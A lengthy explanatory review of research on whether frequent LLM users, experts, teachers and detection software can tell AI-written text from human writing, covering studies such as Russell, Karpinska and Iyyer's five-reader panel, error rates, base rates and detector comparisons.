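# Whether frequent LLM users and experts become reliable detectors of AI-written text

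## How detection is tested and how ordinary readers score

In many experiments, researchers have asked people to tell human writing from text written by large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind tools such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most participants do little better than guessing. But in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) reported that five people who often used LLMs for writing were almost never wrong as a group, while nonexperts in the same study scored near chance. If that skill is real and reasonably common, schools, editors and online platforms could rely on people who have it or train others in it.

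When a reader fails to spot an AI-written essay, the student may get a grade they did not work for. A false accusation can do a writer much more harm. Authors have already lost publishing deals after accusations of AI use, according to *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026), an episode of the American radio programme Marketplace.

### The measures

Most experiments take one of two forms. In the first, readers label single texts as AI-written or human-written, sometimes on a scale of certainty. In the second, they see a pair of texts, one of each kind, and pick the human one. A general tendency to suspect AI does not affect scores on the pair test, because every pair contains exactly one human text. However, the pair test is less like ordinary life, where a teacher has one essay and nothing to compare it with.

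When readers judge texts one at a time, researchers measure two rates. The true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that a reader calls AI-written. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the reader calls AI-written. Suppose a teacher reads 50 essays by an LLM and 50 by students. If the teacher calls 40 of the LLM's essays and 5 of the students' essays AI-written, the true positive rate is 80%, the false positive rate is 10%, and 85 of the 100 verdicts are right. Chance, the average score from random guessing, is 50% here.

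Suppose a colleague calls every essay AI-written. The colleague's true positive rate is 100%, but so is the false positive rate, because the colleague also accuses all 50 honest students. Half of the verdicts are right, about what you would get by flipping a coin. Skill is measured by the difference between the two rates, which here is zero.

The value of a verdict also depends on the base rate, the share of texts that are AI-written. If only 10 of the 100 essays came from an LLM, the same teacher would catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 9 of the other 90. Fewer than half of the 17 accusations would be correct, even though the teacher's skill had not changed. If 90 of the essays came from an LLM, the colleague who accuses everyone would be right 90% of the time without reading the essays. Many experiments avoid this problem by making half of the texts AI-written, but schools and publishers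 cannot choose their base rate.

### Scores of ordinary readers

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) describes an early test that is among the best known. It reports six experiments in which 4,600 people judged short self-descriptions for Airbnb host, freelancer and dating profiles. Each person read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them written by an LLM, and rated each on a five-point scale from definitely AI-generated to definitely human-written. In the three main experiments, which included 4,000 of the participants, people identified the source correctly 50 to 52% of the time.

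Half of the readers of dating profiles were offered a $3 bonus for getting at least 9 of 12 right, but they did no better than the rest. Half of the freelance group were told after every rating whether it was correct, and they also did no better than the others. Self-reported technical knowledge did not help, and people with a university degree scored about one percentage point lower than people without one.

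The profiles came from customised versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3, which predate ChatGPT, so the results are dated in that respect. Clark and colleagues had also found near-chance scores in 2021. The profiles were also short, between 30 and 90 words, and readers typically spent about 14 seconds on each. The experiments are therefore good evidence about quick judgements of short texts, but weaker evidence about more careful reading, such as of an essay.

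More recent tests with a wider range of material have produced somewhat higher scores. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, gave 500 texts in ten genres, half of them written by LLMs, to 214 people. After discarding low-quality responses, they had 7,943 judgements, of which about 59% were correct. Readers were slightly biased towards answering "human". They did better on factual texts and texts with a fixed structure than on more complex genres, and their scores varied with the model that wrote the text.

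Readers also scored above chance in an open online quiz on hotel reviews. By July 2026, Lancaster University's *Text editions* page listed 7,066 scored responses, with a mean of 9.71 out of 15, or 64.8%. Anyone can take the quiz, some groups take it as part of their training, and most of the responses arrived after a newspaper feature about it, so the figure can't be taken as representative of the general public. Readers in *A moral Turing test* (2026), who judged short justifications of moral and non-moral choices, were also consistently above chance but below 75%. Given these three results, "no better than guessing" is too strong a description of ordinary readers in general, although a reader who scores 65% still misjudges about one text in three.

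Two other studies from 2026 reported that readers could not detect machine-written text, but both results need some care. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, asked people to rate news fragments on a slider from certainly machine to certainly human. Across 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, the average ratings for machine-written and human-written news did not differ significantly. But about 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so if readers saw the two kinds in that proportion, fewer than 50 judgements were of human-written news. The published counts are also hard to reconcile, because the paper states that each person rated at least five fragments, which would have produced more than 5,000 judgements. The ratings of machine-written fragments alone are more useful. For all six LLMs, from small downloadable models to GPT-4o, the average was close to the middle of the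 scale, so readers as a group did not strongly suspect any of them.

The other study, *Bot or not* by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, tested fiction and appeared in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. In it, 1,682 adults each read and rated one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. They were also told who had written the story, sometimes falsely. Another 905 people then each read one human story and one ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds* reports scores of roughly 40% in one experiment and 52% in the other. Some press coverage, such as The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026), reported only the lower figure.

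### Mistaken cues

Readers could fail because AI-written text contains no usable signs of its origin, or because they look for the wrong ones. To find out which, Jakesch and colleagues asked another 1,300 people to read the same profiles and mark any that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without guessing who wrote them. These people marked 12.7% of the AI-written profiles as repetitive, against 7.1% of the human ones, and 13.6% as nonsensical, against 9.6%. A simple rule that called a profile AI-written when at least one in three raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers asked directly who wrote the profiles. The AI-written profiles therefore contained faint signs of their origin that ordinary people could notice. On the more recent texts that Kalashnikova and colleagues used, two software detectors reached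 88%, which suggests that readers still miss much of the available information.

A cue is any feature of a text that a reader takes as a sign of who wrote it. Jakesch and colleagues fitted two statistical models to the profiles to find the cues that readers actually used, rather than the cues they named. One model related each feature to whether readers suspected AI, and the other related it to whether AI wrote the profile. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that the feature is associated with an AI verdict in the first model or AI authorship in the second, and a ratio below 1 means that it is associated with a human verdict or human authorship.

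| Feature of the profile | Odds ratio for readers' suspicion of AI | Odds ratio for actual AI authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | 1.105 | 1.233 |
| Repetitive content | 1.083 | 1.470 |
| Grammatical problems | 1.048 | 0.851 |
| Rare word pairs | 1.042 | 0.666 |
| Long words | 1.034 | 0.783 |
| Contractions | 0.947 | 1.134 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.925 | no significant link |
| Family words | 0.910 | no significant link |

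The first two cues were useful, though readers gave repetition much less weight than it deserved. Readers interpreted the next four backwards. They took bad grammar, unusual word pairs and long words as signs of AI, although all three were more common in the human profiles. They took contractions as a sign of human writing, although these were more common in the AI-written profiles. Mentioning a wife or a son made a profile seem human but didn't indicate whether a human had written it.

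Readers' explanations show little agreement on some of these points. In a sample of 800 explanations, readers cited errors as a sign of AI in 7% and as a sign of a human in 5%. Participants in *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also split over good structure, which some took as a sign of AI and others as a sign of a human.

On other cues, readers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Much of what went into these judgements was therefore probably noise or personal habit. A vote among several people tends to cancel out independent errors, but not errors that come from a shared belief.

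Even a weak shared belief can be exploited. Jakesch and colleagues trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, generated many new ones, and kept the top-scoring 20%. Readers took 65.7% of these for human, compared with 51.7% of human-written profiles. If "not sure" counts as suspicion, the true positive rate was 34.3% on the selected profiles and the false positive rate was 48.3% on the human-written ones, so readers would have done better by reversing their verdicts.

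Something similar may explain the 40% in the Villanova experiments. A score that far below chance is unlikely to be bad luck if each experiment had several hundred participants. It would mean that readers noticed a difference between the stories but misjudged which ones were human. People rated the ChatGPT stories higher for quality, but they also rated a story higher when they believed a person had written it. This suggests that readers may have assumed the better story was the human one, and so tended to choose ChatGPT's. Weisberg similarly told the press that people underestimate AI because they assume creative writing needs emotional understanding and lived experience. The experiment used so few stories, though, that the effect could be specific to them.

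### What an average hides

These averages don't rule out a small number of very good readers. If 2% of a group were right 95% of the time and everyone else guessed, the group's average would be 50.9%, well inside the range that Jakesch and colleagues reported. The 59% average in the TURING study could come from 214 people who are each right 59% of the time, or from about 43 who are right 95% of the time and 171 who guess.

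The published spread of scores on the Lancaster quiz gives some idea of how much readers differ in skill. If every visitor had the same 64.8% chance of being right on each review, luck alone would give the scores a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 1.85 points out of 15. The actual figure is 2.24. By a rough calculation, the excess implies that people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A reader two standard deviations above the mean would then be right around 82% of the time in the long run, which is useful but far from infallible. Fifteen reviews per person are too few to establish whether a handful of visitors are much better still.

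Luck makes skilled detectors hard to identify. If 1,000 people guess on 12 texts, about 19 will get ten or more right. In *Can professional translators identify machine-generated text?*, Farrell (2026) gave 69 translators three Italian short stories, two by ChatGPT and one by a human author. The average result was inconclusive, but 16.2% of the translators told the stories apart, a share Farrell reports as statistically significant. A coin toss for each story would get all three right 12.5% of the time. This comparison is loose because the translators rated likelihoods instead of giving yes-or-no answers. In any case, three stories are too few to separate the skilled translators from the lucky ones.

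Some kinds of reader may be better at detection than others. In the Villanova experiments, people who reported more expertise with AI tended to answer correctly more often, but those who reported more expertise with fiction did not. Loth and colleagues found that self-reported familiarity with fake news went with higher accuracy on the source of a text (a correlation of 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect match). But 98% of the fragments were machine-written, so a reader could have scored higher just by being more suspicious. To separate skill from suspicion and luck, an experiment needs a reasonable number of both human and machine texts, and many judgements from each reader. Most of the tests above instead had many readers judge only a few texts each: two stories at Villanova, and 12 or 16 profiles in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues.

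## The test of five frequent LLM users by Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer

For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had five people each judge 300 English non-fiction articles, half of them written by LLMs. Most other experiments collected far fewer judgements from each reader.

### Design

The test used five batches of 60 articles, each with a target length of under 1,000 words. The 30 human articles in each batch came from eight American publications, including the New York Times, National Geographic and the Associated Press. For each human article, the researchers gave an LLM the title, subtitle and approximate length and asked it to write an article. The human and AI articles in a batch therefore covered the same topics at similar lengths, so readers could not use the topic as a clue.

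Readers saw the articles in random order and without titles, and did not know that they came in pairs. They labelled each article as human-written or AI-generated, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, highlighted the passages that influenced them and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. They received no feedback on their accuracy. They judged about 8 to 12 articles an hour, or at least five minutes per article, compared with seconds in the experiments by Jakesch and colleagues.

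Nine people took part. Four "nonexperts", who either did not use LLMs or used them only for tasks other than writing, judged only the first batch. The other five, the expert panel, regularly used LLMs for writing or editing, and the researchers chose them partly for their high scores on the first batch. The panel's results on that batch therefore overstate its ability, and the remaining 240 articles are a fairer test.

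The nonexperts caught 56.7% of the AI articles but also flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. Their confidence was a poor match for their accuracy, averaging 4.03 out of 5, not far below the panel's 4.39 on the same articles.

### Results by batch

The table shows each panel member's true positive rate, with the false positive rate in brackets, both in percent. Each batch had 30 AI-written and 30 human-written articles, so one article changes a rate by 3.3 percentage points. In the last column, an article counts as AI-written if at least three of the five panel members said it was.

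| Batch | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 | Annotator 5 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96.7 (3.3) | 96.7 (0) | 86.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (6.7) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 (0) | 80.0 (30.0) | 100 (0) | 96.7 (13.3) | 93.3 (6.7) | 100 (0) |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 100 (0) | 86.7 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (10.0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| o1-pro | 96.7 (6.7) | 90.0 (10.0) | 16.7 (0) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 96.7 (0) |
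| o1-pro, humanised | 90.0 (23.3) | 86.7 (10.0) | 0 (3.3) | 100 (0) | 93.3 (0) | 100 (0) |
| All batches | 96.7 (6.7) | 88.0 (12.0) | 59.3 (2.0) | 97.3 (6.0) | 93.3 (1.3) | 99.3 (0) |

All five readers had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the AI articles in the first batch. To test whether the readers had only learned to recognize one company's models, the second batch used AI articles from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which four of the five had never used. Three of those four still caught at least 96.7% of the AI articles each. Annotator 2's detection rate fell to 80%, and this reader also mislabeled nine of the 30 human articles as AI-written. Annotator 2 relied more than the others on words typical of AI, and did not know which words Claude overuses.

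In the third batch, GPT-4o wrote the articles and then paraphrased them sentence by sentence. Paraphrasing is a common way to evade detection software, but it had little effect on how well the panel detected the articles.

For the fourth batch, the researchers used o1-pro, a model that reasons at length before it answers, which OpenAI had released during the study. Four readers did about as well as before, but Annotator 3 caught only five of the 30 AI articles. The researchers humanised the AI articles in the fifth batch by having o1-pro avoid the signs of AI that the panel had reported earlier. Annotator 3 then caught none. Annotator 1 still caught 90%, but flagged seven human articles, compared with three in the previous four batches combined, perhaps because the harder texts had made this reader more suspicious. Annotator 4 made no mistakes in either of the last two batches.

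The panel found these texts harder even where its verdicts were right. Average confidence was between 4.38 and 4.48 in the first three batches and fell to 4.21 on the plain o1-pro articles. On the humanised batch, 15.1% of the confidence ratings were at the lowest level.

The majority vote was wrong about one of 300 articles, a plain o1-pro piece about the search for an undiscovered planet in the outer solar system. The three readers who focused most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few signs in either to call it AI-written.

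### The cues

The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the panel's 1,500 explanations into categories that they had developed by hand. One explanation could mention several cues. These were the six most common:

| Cue | Share of explanations | What the panel took as a sign of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Words that LLMs overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Repeated patterns, such as "not only... but also" and lists of exactly three items |
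| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Faultless grammar, with few dashes or ellipses |
| Originality | 23.7% | Safe, predictable writing with no surprises or humour |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who all sound alike, and like the rest of the article |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Too much explanation, or irrelevant detail |

Nonexperts paid attention to some of the same features but misread them. They took any fancy or uncommon word as a sign of AI, while the panel looked for the particular words that LLMs overuse. They expected people to write more grammatically than LLMs, but the human articles contained more errors. They also attributed neutral prose to AI, which led them to mislabel many human articles, since news articles are often neutral. The readers studied by Jakesch and colleagues had made similar mistakes about rare words and grammar.

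The panel relied on different clues for different kinds of article. Vocabulary came up in 57.1% of correct explanations about plain o1-pro articles and 42.3% of those about humanised ones. With o1-pro, the panel also looked harder for signs of a human author. They noticed, for example, that journalists repeat the word "says", while LLMs tend to use synonyms such as "notes" and "explains". Paraphrasing seems to have backfired, since explanations mentioned typical AI words for 88% of the paraphrased articles, compared with 69.8% of the unparaphrased GPT-4o ones.

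Cues that were generally useful could still mislead annotators. They cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations when they mistook human writing for AI text, typically because the writer had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". Annotator 3 took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, but o1-pro also used both. This annotator mentioned formality in none of the explanations for the second and third batches, but in 66.7% of those for the fourth and 83.3% of those for the fifth.

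These percentages show what readers mentioned, which may differ from what decided their verdicts. They are therefore better evidence of which signs skilled readers notice than of how much each sign helps their accuracy.

### Why the vote did better than its members

Between them, the five readers made 140 mistakes in 1,500 judgements, an average accuracy of about 91%. Yet on only one article were three or more of them wrong. This is close to what you would expect if their errors were independent, meaning that one reader's mistake on an article made another's no more likely. With an error rate of 9.3% each, the probability that at least three of five readers are wrong is

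10 × 0.093³ × 0.907² + 5 × 0.093⁴ × 0.907 + 0.093⁵ ≈ 0.007

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly three, four and five errors. There are ten ways to choose three readers out of five, and five ways to choose four. Over 300 articles, 0.007 amounts to about two expected wrong verdicts. Using each reader's own error rate instead of the average gives about 1.5.

The readers looked for different things, which helps explain why their errors overlapped so little. Only Annotator 1 noticed that LLMs kept reusing certain names, although the name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude ones. Annotators 2 and 3 emphasised correct grammar and groups of three. Annotator 4 focused on an article's flow, and Annotator 5 on whether the quotations sounded natural.

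The majority vote of five would be much less reliable if more readers shared a weakness, even if most of the five were good. On the humanised batch, Annotator 3 called every AI article human, so the vote was right about an AI article only when at least three of the other four readers were. Given those readers' individual accuracy, the vote would be expected to miss about one of the 30 AI articles, but it missed none. If a second reader had also called every AI article human, the remaining three would have had to be unanimous, and the vote would be expected to miss between five and eight of the 30, depending on which reader it was.

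### How far to trust an accusation

Half the articles in the study were AI-written, a higher share than in many real settings. Suppose instead that 100 of 1,000 articles are AI-written and that readers have the same overall error rates as in the study. Annotator 2 would catch 88 of the 100 but also flag 108 of the 900 human articles, so only 45% of the flagged articles would be AI-written. Annotator 5 would catch 93 and wrongly flag 12, so about 89% would be AI-written. The two readers' accuracy in the study, 88% and 96%, greatly understates how much they would differ in such a setting.

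These false positive rates are also quite uncertain. Annotator 5 misjudged two of 150 human articles, which is compatible with a true rate of between 4% and 5%. At the upper end of this range, only about 70% of Annotator 5's accusations would be right.

The same applies to the majority vote, which made no false accusations. A panel that wrongly flags 2% of human articles would still judge 150 of them without a mistake about one time in 20, so the study can't rule out a false positive rate of up to about 2%. At that rate, if 10% of articles were AI-written, about 15% of the panel's accusations would be false. This would be a serious problem for a school that treated the panel's verdict as proof, but less so for one that used it as a reason to talk to the student.

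### Limits of the test

Russell and colleagues limited their claims to articles in American English that professionals had written and proofread. They acknowledged that a larger group of readers would support stronger claims about people in general, but each panel member cost them about $865. They wanted to find the upper limit of what people can do without training, which is a reason to pick the best readers available. The result therefore shows that such readers exist, but not how common they are.

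The human articles date from October 2022 to December 2024, and most appeared after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers could not rule out that some contained AI edits. They also did not test texts written jointly by a person and an LLM, which teachers and editors are likely to see often.

It is unclear whether the panel's skill extends to fiction. In a pilot, Annotator 1 and the four nonexperts also judged stories from a Reddit writing forum. Annotator 1's published true positive rate on the stories is 96.7%, but the published false positive rate is 93.3%, which would mean that this reader labeled almost all the human-written stories as AI-generated. That seems unlikely, because the nonexperts' listed false positive rates are also very high, yet according to the accompanying text they did better on stories than on articles. The false positive column may actually show the share of human-written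 stories that readers identified correctly. The researchers thought that Reddit's informal style made the comparison too easy, and did not continue with fiction.

### Comparison with detection software

The researchers also ran the 300 articles through five automatic detectors. Only Pangram, a commercial product, matched the panel. Its version for humanised text caught 149 of the 150 AI articles, the same number as the panel's majority vote. It wrongly flagged four human articles while the panel flagged none, but a difference of four articles could easily be luck. This version was more accurate than any of the five readers individually.

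The other detectors did worse, especially on humanised text. GPTZero, another commercial product, caught 85.3% of the AI articles overall but 46.7% of the humanised ones. Two free detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, caught 23.3% and 6.7% of the humanised articles.

Russell and colleagues also compiled the readers' cues into a guide and asked GPT-4o to use it to identify AI articles and explain its reasoning. GPT-4o caught 78% of the AI articles, with 10.7% false positives, but only one of the 30 humanised ones. This was partly because the researchers had used the same guide to humanise the articles. Four of the five human readers still caught at least 86.7% of the humanised articles, so they must have noticed signs that were not in the guide or that the humanising had not removed.

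*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) soon followed with a larger test of software. It compared four detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and matching passages by four LLMs. At a mid-range threshold, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed 1.3% to 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the LLM. A commercial humanising tool had little effect on Pangram's results for longer passages, but made GPTZero miss about half or more of the AI passages in most categories. Jabarian and Imas accepted that expert readers can detect AI-written text, but argued that relying on them is impractical because there is too much text to screen.

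More recent tests confirm that the best detectors very rarely flag human writing as AI-generated. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the versions of Pangram and GPTZero available in June 2026, and neither flagged any of 495 human passages. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period before AI text was common. These samples are far larger than the 150 human articles that the panel read, so they support much stronger claims about false positives. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and GPTZero had very low false positive rates on essays from before ChatGPT, but the rates rose when verdicts of "mixed" authorship were counted as AI use.

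Detection software still misses a lot of AI text in some conditions. When LLMs imitated a particular author's style, the three products that Epoch AI tested missed between 10% and 18% of passages, and about a quarter or more of the scientific ones. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 LLM versions rewrite scientific abstracts. Pangram wrongly flagged only 1 of 5,000 human abstracts, but the share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model. Like Annotator 3, software can do well on several models and then fail on a new one. The rewritten abstracts were a harder case than the panel's articles in one respect, because they kept the content of a human original.

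General-purpose LLMs have also become good detectors. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 of them with a simple prompt asking whether a person or an AI had written a document. The team included Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, as well as an employee of Pangram. On a sample of 860 documents, accuracy rose from 55% for GPT-4o to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2, and most of the remaining errors involved human text that an LLM had rewritten or polished. On a much larger collection, Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same share as Pangram, and flagged one of 9,687 human documents as AI-written.

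This weakens the case that Russell and colleagues made for human readers. They had recommended people for high-stakes decisions because people could explain their judgments, while most detectors gave only a score or a label. Current LLMs can quote suspicious passages and give reasons, and Desai and colleagues found that these reasons broadly agree with earlier research on AI writing. LLMs are also far cheaper, with GPT-6.1 Sol costing about three cents per document, while the 2025 study paid each reader $2.82 per article, or about $14 for a panel of five. The panel matched the best software of early 2025 on text by the LLMs of that time, but that doesn't show whether the same five people would keep up with current detectors on text by newer LLMs.

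## Whether frequent use or professional expertise explains the skill

The title of the paper by Russell and colleagues attributes the panel's skill to frequent use of ChatGPT for writing. But most of the five members also wrote or edited for a living, and all of them qualified for the panel by scoring well on the task itself. To see which of these factors matters, we have to look at how the researchers chose the panel and at tests of other groups.

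### The selection of the panel

In the project's initial pilot, five freelancers read the first batch of 60 articles. Four scored near chance. The fifth, who edited AI-written text every day, made two mistakes and became Annotator 1.

Russell and colleagues then looked for more people like Annotator 1. They recruited ten native English speakers who often used LLMs, had edited LLM output and had a professional background in writing or editing. Each recruit first judged five hard articles, which at most two of the five pilot readers had got right. Five recruits got at least four of these right and went on to the rest of the batch, where the pass mark was 54 out of 60. Four passed and joined the panel. The main text mentions only these four, and an appendix describes the full procedure.

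Four out of ten people with the desired background qualified, but the group was so small that the true share could be as low as about 12% or as high as about 74% (a 95% confidence interval). Someone guessing would pass the five-article screen 19% of the time, and a reader who could judge 80% of such articles correctly would fail it about a quarter of the time. On the longer test, a guesser would reach 54 out of 60 only about once in 20 billion attempts, so luck can't explain how the panel qualified. Bad luck may still have excluded a capable reader or two.

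Selecting annotators by score seems to have inflated the panel's first results only slightly. The panel averaged 94.7% correct on the first batch and 93.7% on the next two. Its average fell to 85.7% on the two o1-pro batches, almost entirely because of Annotator 3, who had qualified with exactly 54. The other four still averaged about 94%.

The selection creates a bigger problem for the explanation of the skill. These are the backgrounds of all nine readers:

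| Reader | Use of LLMs | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexpert | A few times | Writer |
| Nonexpert | Daily, but not for writing | Finance and operations |
| Nonexpert | A few times | Transcription, editing and data entry |
| Nonexpert | Never | English tutor, copywriter and author |
| Annotator 1 | Daily | Freelance editor, writer and proofreader |
| Annotator 2 | Weekly | Editor and proofreader |
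| Annotator 3 | Daily | Copyeditor and proofreader |
| Annotator 4 | Weekly | Freelance content writer |
| Annotator 5 | Weekly | Language teacher |

Three of the four nonexperts wrote or edited for work, so a writing profession was not enough. One nonexpert used LLMs daily and three panel members used them only weekly, so daily use was neither sufficient nor necessary. This fits the idea that the skill comes from using LLMs for writing. A plausible explanation is that people who edit an LLM's drafts have to closely read many texts that they know are AI-written.

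But the evidence for this is weak. If background made no difference and four of the 14 people (ten recruits and four nonexperts) qualified, all four would be recruits 21% of the time. That calculation ignores the nonexperts' very low scores, which strengthen the contrast. However, the five recruits who failed the screen never took the full test, so the average score of people who often use LLMs for writing is unknown. Six of the ten recruits had the same kind of background as the panel and still didn't qualify, so something else must separate them from the four who did.

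Russell and colleagues acknowledged that some people unfamiliar with LLMs may also be reliable detectors. They chose readers by score, which suited their search for the upper limit of human ability but does not justify the broader claim in their title about people who frequently use ChatGPT for writing.

### Frequency of use in larger samples

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of frequent use on a much larger group. Each of 254 native Czech speakers read 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and chose the one they thought was human. Before the test, they rated how often they used LLMs on an eight-point scale from never to every day.

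Frequent use had no significant effect on performance, although the researchers had expected frequent users to do better. This held whether or not participants learned after each pair if they were right. Education also had no significant effect, and field of study had no consistent effect, although 46 participants had studied philology.

This result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, if people who never use LLMs scored 50% without feedback, daily users could score around 70%. More importantly, the question covered every kind of use, so a student who asks ChatGPT to explain statistics every day and an editor who rewrites its drafts every day would have given the same answer. The finding is therefore evidence against the idea that any regular contact with LLMs makes people good detectors, but it provides little evidence about people who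 use them for writing.

General reasoning ability may explain part of the difference between readers. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) gave participants short texts from social media and blogs, along with several psychological tests. According to Temple University, where the team works, the final sample was 194 people and the posts were about 50 words long. Average accuracy was 57%, but the best tenth of participants scored above 70%. People who did better on Raven's matrices, a visual pattern-completion test, were also better at telling human posts from AI ones, while empathy made no difference.

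Chein and colleagues also found that heavier smartphone and social media users were more likely to mistake AI posts for human ones, perhaps because they had grown used to AI-written material. But social media readers rarely find out which posts were AI-written, so their exposure is very different from that of someone who asks an LLM for a draft and knows where it came from.

### Suspicion when nobody asks

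In all of these tests, people knew that some of the texts came from an AI. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (Zhu and Molnar, 2025) examines how people react when nobody mentions AI. In the first experiment, 647 American adults read an email from a fictional sender called Alex, such as a thank-you note or a job application. ChatGPT had written all the emails. One group learned this, a second wrongly believed that Alex had written the email alone, a third knew only that it could be either, and a fourth was told nothing about its origin. Everyone then rated Alex on ten traits, including sincerity and intelligence.

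On a standardised scale, the average rating was 0.39 when people believed that Alex had written the email and −0.94 when they knew that AI had. With no information it was 0.43, so these readers seem to have taken the email for Alex's own work. Among those who knew that it could be either, the average was 0.13. Zhu and Molnar estimated how likely this group thought AI authorship was by assuming that people average the two certain ratings, weighted by probability:

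(0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19

Even when reminded that a text might be AI-written, people behaved as if the chance of that were only about one in five.

Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, reported that a second experiment seven months later, with 654 adults and messages such as texts and a dating profile, had the same outcome. Molnar told Dolan that people who often sent AI-written or AI-edited messages were no more likely to suspect that others did. In The Conversation, Molnar wrote that frequent users (those who used AI at least every other day), occasional users and nonusers all tended to assume that a person had written the message.

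The first experiment measured use of AI for writing messages separately from other use, which makes it more relevant to the panel than the Czech study. But only 13.6% of participants, about 88 people, used AI for messages at least every other day. About 22 of them were in the group that received no information, which is too few to detect a small difference in suspicion.

More basically, the participants in these experiments rated a sender and never had to decide who wrote the text, so their results don't contradict the panel's. Someone could be very good at detecting AI text when asked and still read a friend's apology without wondering who wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of 30 studies, lists a small experiment that suggests how large this gap can be. In it, 21 women chatted with a partner who was either a person or an AI. They identified the partner correctly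 85% of the time when they knew in advance that it might be an AI, but only 52% when they did not.

The panel's scores therefore come from readers who were already looking for AI. Teachers may often be looking for it too, and Molnar thinks suspicion is unusually high at universities. His team is now testing whether high stakes, such as grades or hiring decisions, make people more alert. Readers who have no reason to suspect AI may not use their skill at detecting it.

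### Language technology researchers

Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, also tried to find the upper limit of human ability, but with a different kind of expert. Their 19 participants all had expertise in language technology and experience with LLM output. Six were final-year undergraduates with one or two years of research experience in detecting AI text, three had or were taking master's degrees, six were PhD students and four were postdocs. They judged texts in their native languages, and their average accuracy was 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages.

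This supports the view that experienced readers can do far better than chance, and extends it well beyond English journalism. But the average comes mostly from tasks that were easier than the panel's. Most tasks used pairs of texts, and in ten of the 21 the annotators also saw examples beforehand. In only two tasks did annotators judge one text at a time. Their accuracy on those was 80% for Russian academic summaries and 50.1% for Arabic dialect tweets, or about 58% combined.

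Even with pairs, accuracy depended heavily on the material. One undergraduate picked the human text in only 50.7% of pairs of Vietnamese Wikipedia passages, while accuracy on Vietnamese news was 80.3%. All five annotators who judged answers from a Chinese question-and-answer site scored 99% or 100%. Wang and colleagues suggested that Wikipedia is hard because LLMs are trained on so much of it. In other genres, human texts were recognizable by their specific names, dates and figures, local and religious references, and more varied length and structure.

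The researchers deliberately left out people with little experience of LLMs. Without such a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the 87.6% is due to the annotators' experience and how much to texts that anyone could have told apart. Experience does not guarantee success. Wang and colleagues list an earlier test in which six frequent LLM users scored between 41% and 94% on Reddit posts and scientific abstracts.

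### Teachers, lecturers and reviewers

Subject experts, such as teachers and peer reviewers, know what good writing in their field looks like, but they may not know what AI writing looks like unless they also work with LLMs. Most tests suggest that subject knowledge alone does little to help them detect it.

In an early study summarised by Milička and colleagues, Fleckenstein and colleagues (2024) tested whether teachers could tell AI essays from those of students learning English as a foreign language. Novice teachers could not. Experienced teachers did slightly better on high-quality essays but failed on weak ones, probably because they did not realise that an LLM can write badly on request. Both groups were overconfident.

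Chein and colleagues describe earlier studies with similarly modest results. In one, high school teachers picked the right essay from a pair 70% of the time and their students 62%, but confidence in their subject knowledge was unrelated to accuracy. In another, college faculty did no better than their students. Some evidence suggests that expertise or experience helps. Computer science PhD students were much better at spotting AI-written scientific abstracts than AI-written encyclopedia articles, and people with more experience of haiku were better at judging haiku.

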